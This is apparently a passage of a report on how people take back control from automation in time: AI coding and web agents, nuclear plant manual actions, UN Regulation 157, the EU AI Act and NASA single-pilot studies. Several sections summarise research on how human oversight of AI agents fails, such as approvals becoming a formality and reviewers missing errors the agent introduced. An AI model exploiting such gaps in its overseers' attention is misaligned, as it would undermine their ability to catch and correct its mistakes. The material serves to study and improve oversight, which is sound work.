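In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid makes a similar distinction. Some systems are safe once they are off, and an automatic switch can turn them off if people are too slow. Stock markets, for example, suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Other systems have to keep working until they reach a state of minimum risk. A self-driving car may need some tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port. McDermid considers these systems the hardest to make safe, because they have to keep working properly when part of the system has failed.

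### Nominal and effective intervention

An operator can have a stop button or an approval box and still have little influence on what happens. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the software as a program that sometimes requests input from a person, and classifies arrangements by how far that input can change the result. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the program or let it continue. In "endpoint action", the person makes one real choice after the program has done its work. In "involved interaction", the person makes several real choices along the way.

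Their example is a route planner, which can offer one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or ask about the driver's preferences as it plans. In theory, a single choice at the end could replace 20 yes-or-no questions, but the driver would have to choose from a list of more than a million options. Answering the questions is easier because they divide the work into manageable pieces.

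Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction between person and program, partly because each question shows the person something of what the program is doing. But their formal model assumes that the person answers instantly. They consider time only in a separate list of ways such arrangements fail, which includes late notification and too little time to react. An operator with full power to change the outcome may therefore have no effective control, like the Tempe driver, whose alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The power to stop a system can be very effective even without any other power, and at Knight it might have saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

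Approving an agent's actions one by one can also become a formality. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, describes a typical moment when an agent stops partway through a task to ask permission to run a command. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), some users of AI tools said they approved commands without examining them.

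### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most extensive figures on how people supervise an agent. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier, though the figure then fell somewhat.

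New users interrupted about 5% of stretches of the agent's work, and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users let the agent act without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, and new users in about 20%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and the figures do not measure whether they interrupted at the right moments.

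The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. The user then has to compare options but not find them, which is much less work than taking over.

The most common reason people interrupted the agent was to correct it or give it missing information (32% of interruptions). Only about 14% of interruptions came from people who had received enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. Combined with the interruption rates, this suggests that people took work back partway through roughly one stretch of agent work in a hundred. This estimate excludes people who continued by hand after the agent had finished. The figures come from one company's product, and Anthropic used its own AI model to classify the reasons.

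People stepped in more when they shared tasks on the web with an agent. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 20 tasks each, such as finding a flight within a budget. On the standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93 seconds and the person for 24. One group of users seldom stepped in, but when they did, they usually did so late in the task and tended to finish it themselves. These were real takeovers, but the tasks were short and had no deadline.

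A supervisor who steps in at an agent's first mistake can waste effort. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents carrying out ordinary computer tasks corrected 659 of their 1,202 errors, or 55%, without help. The students in Kerstholt's runner task, where most declines reversed by themselves, faced much the same choice. Waiting a little is sensible if the agent is editing a draft, but much riskier if its next action is to send the draft to a customer.

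Supervising several agents at once is harder. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers worked on sets of six small programming jobs for up to 20 minutes. At the busiest moment, they had an average of 2.3 agents running with ordinary tools and 3.25 with a display that showed which agents needed attention. They also finished 63% more jobs per minute with the display, but did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Before the experiment, 11 of the 16 said that they missed changes in an agent's status, and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions. A better display can show a person sooner which agent is stuck, but the person still has to work out why.

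Stopping an AI agent seems fairly easy for people who are watching it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people overseeing agents that operated a screen often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Eight of them also described looking back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly.

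### Checking what an agent has done

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people check code written by an AI agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions.

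Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes with a result. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairs, so the gap overstates the extra time spent checking. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They could move on whenever they were satisfied, so these failures happened less because time was short than because participants saw no reason to spend more of it.

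The advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and the beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how much slower people are with code they did not write. Their 35 participants wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

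| | Written by hand | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

The unseen program had five errors and the others four, which partly explains why it took longer. Using the chatbot had saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added only 30 seconds to debugging, so it was worthwhile on a task this small. But someone who steps in after an agent has worked alone for 45 minutes may be closer to the position of participants debugging the unseen program. The programs were also only one function long, and several participants expected the gap to grow with larger ones.

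Some participants also described repeatedly pasting error messages back into a chatbot without getting a working program. When they gave up, they had used a lot of time and understood the problem no better. Under a real deadline, they would have taken over late and had to start almost from the beginning.

Displays that reduce the time needed to check an agent's work do not necessarily make the checking more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people ran several web tasks at once and returned to check the results. In one task, comparing annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants found the agent's record of its steps long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. In a later test with 12 people, a redesigned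 display helped them find errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Continuing the work by hand

No published study appears to measure a full takeover from an AI agent against a deadline, from the first warning to a stable result. The closest is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a browser game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody told the students that they would have to work on the program again.

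The students then answered questions about their code and had 20 minutes to add three features, including a reset button and a new way to win. Everyone now had only the limited chatbot. The agent's users had built better games in less time, but they scored much lower on the questions and extended their games only about as well as the other group. After adjusting for how well the first version worked, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent's users did worse at adding features, which suggests that good code had made up for poor understanding.

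The unadjusted result is probably more useful for someone taking over, because working code is a real advantage. But these students had given the agent its instructions and could see each change it made. They did not have to interrupt it halfway through or find a fault, and nothing got worse while they worked. The time limit only restricted how much they could do. An engineer repairing a live service after an agent has failed would lack most of these advantages.

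Long use of agents may also weaken a person's ability to continue by hand. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, and presumably they would once have spent some of that time writing code themselves. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in plant operators, but a one-session experiment cannot measure it.

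Good notes might make it easier to resume partly finished work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at set points and had other agents finish the work. When the second agent received a record or summary of the earlier work along with the code, it typically needed 20% to 59% fewer steps, though its chance of solving the problem changed less. The second agents were all AI models, which read much faster than people. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents produce text six to nine times faster than adults read, so a full record that helps another agent could take a person longer to read than the deadline allows.

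## How design rules and assistance deal with the shortage of time

An organisation that expects a person to take over can check beforehand whether they will have enough time to do the work. If they won't, it can provide an earlier warning, give them help, or let the automation handle the emergency. US nuclear regulators have worked out this check in unusual detail, because many plants plan to protect equipment by hand during a fire.

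### Testing a manual action in a nuclear plant

The NRC's 2007 fire guide describes the check in four steps. Engineers first calculate the time available, for example from how long the reactor can go without a particular pump. They can assume that the fire destroys everything in a room immediately, or model how it would spread. If a fault could appear at any moment, they assume it appears at the moment that leaves the least time.

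Next they measure the time required by having a randomly chosen crew with the minimum number of staff carry out the action as realistically as safety allows. The measurement runs from the first sign of fire until the crew has confirmed that the action worked. In the third step, they compare this time with the time available, and the action is feasible if the crew needs less.

In the fourth step, engineers allow for whatever the demonstration left out. A real fire can bring smoke, a stiff valve, a locked door or water on the floor, and another crew may be slower. The action is reliable only if:

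demonstrated time + margin ≤ time available

If the action fails the test, the plant can store tools closer to the job or divide the work among more people, then test the action again. Otherwise it has to protect the equipment another way, such as with a fire barrier and automatic sprinklers.

The margin is hard to determine because nobody can test it with a real fire at a working reactor. In 2004 a panel of six experts tried to estimate it. In one of their cases, a fire threatens a plant's cooling-water system and two operators have to secure the backup. They collect instructions from the control room and walk to different rooms. One pulls electrical breakers so that the backup's valves stay in position, the other closes a valve by hand, and both report by radio. The panel assumed that a demonstration had taken 24 minutes. When the experts allowed for the conditions of a real fire, their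 estimates of the total time ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. One expert thought that closing the valve, which took 4 minutes in the demonstration, might take 14.

In a harder version, the fire had already closed three of the backup's valves, and an operator had to reopen them. This raised the assumed time to 32 minutes, and the experts' additions brought the total to between 43 and 60 minutes.

The panel settled on a margin of at least 100%, which would keep the ratio of time required to time available at 0.5 or below. An action that takes 24 minutes in a demonstration would need at least 48 minutes available. The NRC was then considering a rule on such actions but later abandoned it, and the guide says plants need not always show that twice the required time is available.

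NRC's *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016) applies the same comparison to manual actions in general. An acceptable margin is the longest time an operator would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If the worst such mistake took 12 minutes to correct, a 24-minute action would need 36 minutes. When the margin is below 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely, and the plant should check its estimate by at least two methods. Later, every crew performs the action in real time in a full simulator. If no manual strategy works, the plant should consider automating the action.

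### Why an average margin can mislead

A plant that compares two single figures can still underestimate the danger. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) points out that such figures can mask the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions. The alternative is to use distributions, as the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method does, and calculate *P*t, the chance of running out of time. If the times required and available are normally distributed and independent, then:

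*P*t = Φ((*R* − *A*) ÷ √(*r*² + *a*²))

Here *R* and *A* are the average times required and available, *r* and *a* are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a job takes 24 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 5, and the time available averages 36 minutes with a standard deviation of 6. The average crew has 12 minutes to spare, but about 6% of attempts finish too late. If the average time available rises to 48 minutes, that share falls to about 0.1%.

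The time available and the time the crew needs may not be independent, because a severe fire can shorten the deadline and also slow the crew. With a correlation of −0.5 between them, the chance of finishing late rises to about 10% with the original time available and 0.6% with double that time. Doubling the time still helps a great deal, but less than in the first calculation.

The nuclear methods remain in use, though one of them has changed. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation of what its staff would do in a fire, follows the 2007 guide. In *Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), the NRC announced the fifth revision of the broader fire guide that tells its staff how to use the 2007 guide. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) was used to work out minimum response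 times for operators, but that edition is now inactive. Its replacement, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which ANS reaffirmed in 2024, gives methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times of a plant's own actions. The change makes sense because the NRC had warned that the older intervals came from tests with analogue controls and might not be accurate for other kinds.

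These methods are for slower emergencies than most of those in cars and aircraft. The NRC fire guide treats tens of minutes as a short time, and says its method may not be able to determine whether a complicated action is reliable when so little time is available. A car's designer could make the same comparison, but would often have to conclude that the car should act by itself.

### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

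UN Regulation 157 takes a similar approach to cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. It came into force in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amended version has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. After asking the driver to take over, the car must keep driving and strengthen the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It then slows down with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

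A driver therefore normally gets at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop, though a severe failure can shorten this time. The car itself has to brake or steer away from an imminent collision, so the regulation does not rely on the driver to avoid one.

When the car can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the request early enough to stop completely beforehand. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s². It therefore has to make the request at least 524 metres, or about 19 seconds, before the motorway ends. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres and 14 seconds are enough.

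Ten seconds is a reasonable time to give most drivers to take over. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf cite research suggesting that 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a comfortable takeover. But in Kuehn and colleagues' experiment, some drivers had not taken over after 10 seconds, and the slower of those who had been playing Tetris needed 12 to 15 seconds to look at a mirror and the speedometer. The regulation gives less protection to a driver who takes over promptly without having looked around than to one who does nothing, because the car stops if the driver doesn't take over.

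A UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted by early 2026, covers more kinds of road and also driverless vehicles. It relies mainly on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from tests and analysis that its system is safe enough. A manufacturer that relies on a driver to take over would have to justify the warning time for its own design. This is closer to the nuclear approach, and its value will depend on how hard regulators question the manufacturer's figures.

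### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it sets no time for taking back control. These systems include software that screens job applicants or helps to keep an electricity supply safe. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Providers must also help overseers guard against relying too much on the system. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

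The article does not specify how much warning overseers should get or how long they should have to understand a problem. A provider could therefore install a stop button that overseers would not have time to press. A regulator could object that such oversight is not effective, but would have no figure to cite.

A single figure would not suit both recruitment and electricity supply. But the Act could have required providers to compare the time an operator needs with the time available, as nuclear plants do, without setting a figure for either. Technical standards may still add this requirement.

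The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when these duties would start to apply to most high-risk systems. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 mostly does not cover cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws.

| Rule | Does it set a number? | If the person is too slow |
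|---|---|---|
| NRC fire guide, 2007 | No, but its expert panel suggested a 100% margin | The plant may not rely on the action |
| NRC guidance on manual actions, 2016 | No minimum, but closer review if the margin is under 30 minutes | The plant should consider automation |
| UN Regulation 157 | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop | The car stops itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | The article does not say |

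### A second pilot on the ground

A second person who has been following events can help at once, whereas crews whose captain was resting lost time waiting for him and then briefing him. An airline that flew with one pilot would have to find this second person elsewhere. From 2012, NASA used workshops and simulations to study whether that person could be on the ground. Johnson summarises this work in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*.

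In NASA's concept, an operator on the ground would look after several aircraft, much as an airline dispatcher does. If one got into trouble, a ground operator would give it full attention and act as its first officer. The captain would stay in command unless incapacitated.

In a preliminary study, pilots flew a full simulated flight both together and alone, with no extra help. They made more errors and had a higher workload when alone, but the errors were minor, mostly missed radio calls, and the pilots called the workload manageable. However, they thought they could not have coped alone in bad weather, at an unfamiliar airport or with a failure on board.

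The first air-ground experiment tested the effect of separating the two pilots. Airline-qualified pilots worked sometimes side by side and sometimes in separate rooms with an open microphone, flying difficult scenarios in which they had to divert to another airport. Separation made little difference to how well they flew, but it left them confused much more often about what the other pilot was doing, and most of them preferred to sit together. A pilot in another room cannot see a colleague reach for a switch and has to be told.

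NASA then built tools to replace what the separated pilots had lost. Touch-sensitive panels showed who was responsible for each task and whether the other pilot had acknowledged an action. The pilots could also see each other on video, and they shared charts and a map of traffic, weather and possible new routes. The second experiment compared a pilot on the ground with these tools, a pilot on the ground without them, and a normal crew of two. The pilots managed every flight successfully. With the tools, they exchanged more information and did so faster, especially acknowledgements. They still preferred flying together but agreed that working apart looked feasible.

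### Starting with little awareness

NASA's third experiment addressed the problem of a helper who knows nothing about the emergency by comparing two ways of organising the ground staff. In the "hybrid" arrangement, the operator who had been watching the troubled aircraft became its first officer and passed the other aircraft to colleagues. In the "specialist" arrangement, that operator passed the troubled aircraft to a specialist who had not been following it.

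The experiment found no meaningful difference between the two arrangements, although the specialists should have been at a disadvantage. Starting with little situation awareness had no measurable effect on the ground operators' workload or on their awareness once they were helping. Johnson concludes that, with appropriate displays, they could step in and help.

If this is right, the 30-second briefing in the invented 200-second emergency may be longer than necessary. Reducing it to 10 seconds would cut the pair's total from 220 seconds to 200, exactly the time available. A good display can give the helper facts that the busy pilot would otherwise have to explain.

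However, the result depended on the task as well as the displays. All the scenarios were diversions during the approach or arrival, and none required operators to work out why an instrument was wrong. An operator helping to choose an airport mainly needs the aircraft's position and facts about weather, traffic and runways, which a screen can show well. The ground station also had a planner that suggested places to land.

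The operators also joined to assist a captain who had been flying the aircraft and was still in command. This is much easier than taking over from automation with nobody else in control. The captain who returned to the cockpit on Air France 447 had displays too, but some had been wrong, and the people there could not explain what had happened.

Johnson's overview does not give the number of participants or any statistics for the experiment, so the result is encouraging but does not show that initial awareness is unimportant. NASA planned a fourth study, on automation to help one operator monitor several aircraft at once.

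Relying on a ground operator also creates new ways to fail. The radio link can drop out, so NASA's concept required cockpit automation that could land the aircraft by itself if the link failed and the pilot was incapacitated. Many aircraft may also need help at once. Suppose that 100 aircraft share three specialists and that, on average, one aircraft needs a specialist at any time. If the emergencies are independent, more than three aircraft will need one only about 2% of the time. But if a storm closes an airport and the ten aircraft flying there all need a specialist at once, at least seven will have to wait.

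### Help with diagnosis and choosing an option

NASA's landing planner is a typical aid for option assessment. It searched for a path to every runway within 150 miles, treating bad weather and high ground as obstacles, then estimated the risk of each path and ranked the choices. Nearly all the pilots liked having it, but most wanted more explanation of its choices. Johnson reports the pilots' opinions but not whether they chose better or faster with it.

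In the 200-second emergency, one person needed 260 seconds, including 120 to assess three options. If a planner ranked the options, the person might check only the first, which would save 80 seconds and bring the total to 180. Spending 30 seconds reading the explanation that NASA's pilots wanted would raise the total to 210, which is 10 seconds too long. An explanation is therefore most useful if the operator can read it before the emergency or take it in at a glance.

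Skipping the check is also dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues describe automation bias, in which people do worse with a decision aid than without one, for example by missing an obstacle that the aid also missed. In one study of health software, people made such errors even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the aid. Warnings not to rely on a system may therefore have little effect.

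Diagnosis aids have the same weakness, and a wrong diagnosis can lead the operator to consider only the wrong options. The Airbus A350 diagnosed its own faults correctly in the European simulator studies, but an aid trained on or programmed for known faults is likely to be least reliable when the fault is unfamiliar.

### Prepared routines

A prepared routine saves time by replacing some of the thinking. The NRC fire guide distinguishes reactive actions, in which staff first notice and diagnose a fault, from preventive ones, which they carry out without further diagnosis as soon as they know where the fire is. The operators in the 24-minute example acted preventively, without waiting to see whether the cooling system would fail.

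Plants test these routines on real crews, unlike most forms of assistance, but crews also have to keep practising them. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes research in which people forgot step-by-step procedures more readily than continuous skills such as keeping a model aircraft on target. Even those who had learned to control the model aircraft did worse for the first 15 minutes after a break of one to two years. The NRC guide therefore recommends repeated demonstrations for complex actions.

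A routine can also be wrong for the situation. Knight Capital's staff made the losses worse by following a common routine, removing the new code. A safe routine needs either a quick way to recognise when it applies or a first action that does little harm when the routine doesn't apply.

Prepared routines are one of six planning guidelines that Neerincx and colleagues published in 2026 for teams of people and AI agents. They compare such routines to plays in a sports playbook, in which everyone knows their part when the team calls one. The other guidelines advise planners to:

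- forecast problems and shortages of resources before they become urgent
- let the division of work change with urgency and workload
- adapt how much information people receive to the situation
- help people trust the agents neither too much nor too little
- keep monitoring the team's performance and condition

Neerincx and colleagues drew these design guidelines from research literature and two expert workshops, one of them with 21 participants. Nobody has tested whether a team that follows all six handles a takeover better. The advice is sensible, particularly the recommendation to plan in advance when people will intervene in decisions with serious consequences, but following some of it could take up time the operator needs for the takeover. Agents that ask operators to question their assumptions may improve trust during quiet periods but get in the way when there are 20 seconds left.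 Neerincx and colleagues recognise this problem and call for ways of supporting trust that add little mental effort. They also note that monitoring people's workload can conflict with their privacy.

### Shared control

In most driving systems, the driver and the automation trade control, taking turns at the task. In shared control, both perform the same task at the same time. For example, a motor might gently turn the steering wheel towards the automation's planned path, while the driver feels the force and can push against it. If the automation fails, the driver's hands are already on the wheel, so there is no handover to wait for.

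de Winter and colleagues wrote their paper as a debate, after years of arguing the question in front of students. One author defends shared control of this kind, and another argues that traded control is better for road safety. They finally agree that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones. This is a considered judgment by specialists, but only a few experiments have compared the two directly. By contrast, they note that a 2019 review covered 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take back traded control.

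Critics also point out that shared control improves performance only slightly over driving by hand. Its supporters reply that its purpose is to keep the driver able to catch a failure. That is a fair reply, but it means experiments should measure what happens when the automation fails, not just how well people drive while it works.

The main drawback of shared control is that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and continue driving, so it doesn't help someone who wants to answer e-mails on the motorway. It also suits only tasks that a person could do alone at the same speed, so it could not have helped anyone control Knight's router as it handled 1,500 trades a second. And if the automation misreads the road, its force on the wheel will push the driver the wrong way.

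### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation changes how much it does from moment to moment, for instance by taking on more when the operator is overloaded or performing badly. Liang and colleagues propose cars that would similarly adapt the deadline by adjusting the warning time to each driver.

In *Adaptive Automation*, a 2020 review for the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved people's performance and their understanding of the automation. It also helped them recognise and recover from automation failures. This second finding matters more for takeovers, but there was less research on it. Neerincx and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which a similar approach made work in a real command-and-control setting more efficient, but that does not show that people recovered better from failures.

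Adaptive systems worked better when they followed the conventions of a human crew, such as telling a colleague when taking over the radio. A machine that silently takes over a task can leave the operator unsure who is doing it. De Winter and colleagues call the resulting mistakes mode errors, in which a person does something that would be right if the system were in a different mode. These errors are more likely when a system has many modes and changes between them by itself. If high workload triggers the change, it will come when the operator is least likely to notice. An adaptive system may therefore save an overloaded operator some work, but the operator may then have to spend time finding out what it has done.

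### Stopping before asking for help

All these kinds of assistance still leave a person working under time pressure. Alternatively, the automation can reach a stable state first and involve a person afterwards. A driverless taxi that cannot work out how to pass a blocked road can stop and send a question to a remote worker, who may tell it which way to go. The worker has to understand a stationary scene, and the car still does the driving. There is no takeover time because nobody on board is expected to take over.

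This approach also requires less of the person than a minimal risk manoeuvre that begins only after a driver has failed to respond. But it works only if the car detects that it needs to stop. The Uber car in Tempe did not predict a collision until it was too late, so a plan to stop and request help would not have saved the pedestrian.

Stopping can cause harm too. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was. The first version of Regulation 157 had cars stop in their own lane, which avoids the risk of pulling over but leaves a stationary car in front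 of motorway traffic.

Remote workers can also become overloaded. In December 2025 a power cut put out many traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars could treat the dark junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation. The company said a surge of requests had delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Because the cars stopped while they waited, nobody had to take over in a hurry, but the resulting queue could be serious if it blocked an ambulance.

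### Systems that cannot simply stop

A pilot cannot stop on a hard shoulder as a driver can. Steady flight at a safe height gives the pilot time to think, but it uses fuel and works only if the automation can still fly the aircraft. On the Hawaiian flight, a backup autopilot could have helped only if it took its attitude information from a source other than the failed gyroscope.

Some small aircraft can now land themselves. Garmin's Autoland system chooses an airport, reports its actions to air traffic control and other aircraft, flies the approach and stops on the runway. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. For a single pilot who becomes unconscious, this is much better than any warning. But the system needs working engines, controls and sensors. A system that can land the aircraft after an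 ordinary failure may not be able to after engine debris has torn through the wing, as happened on Qantas 32.

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for a long time afterwards. The NRC guide therefore requires plants to show that they can maintain a safe shutdown as well as reach it. Losing the cooling water supply soon after shutdown is generally worse than losing it later, because the fuel gives off less heat over time. Automatic shutdown greatly extends the time available, but people may still have to restore cooling before that time runs out.
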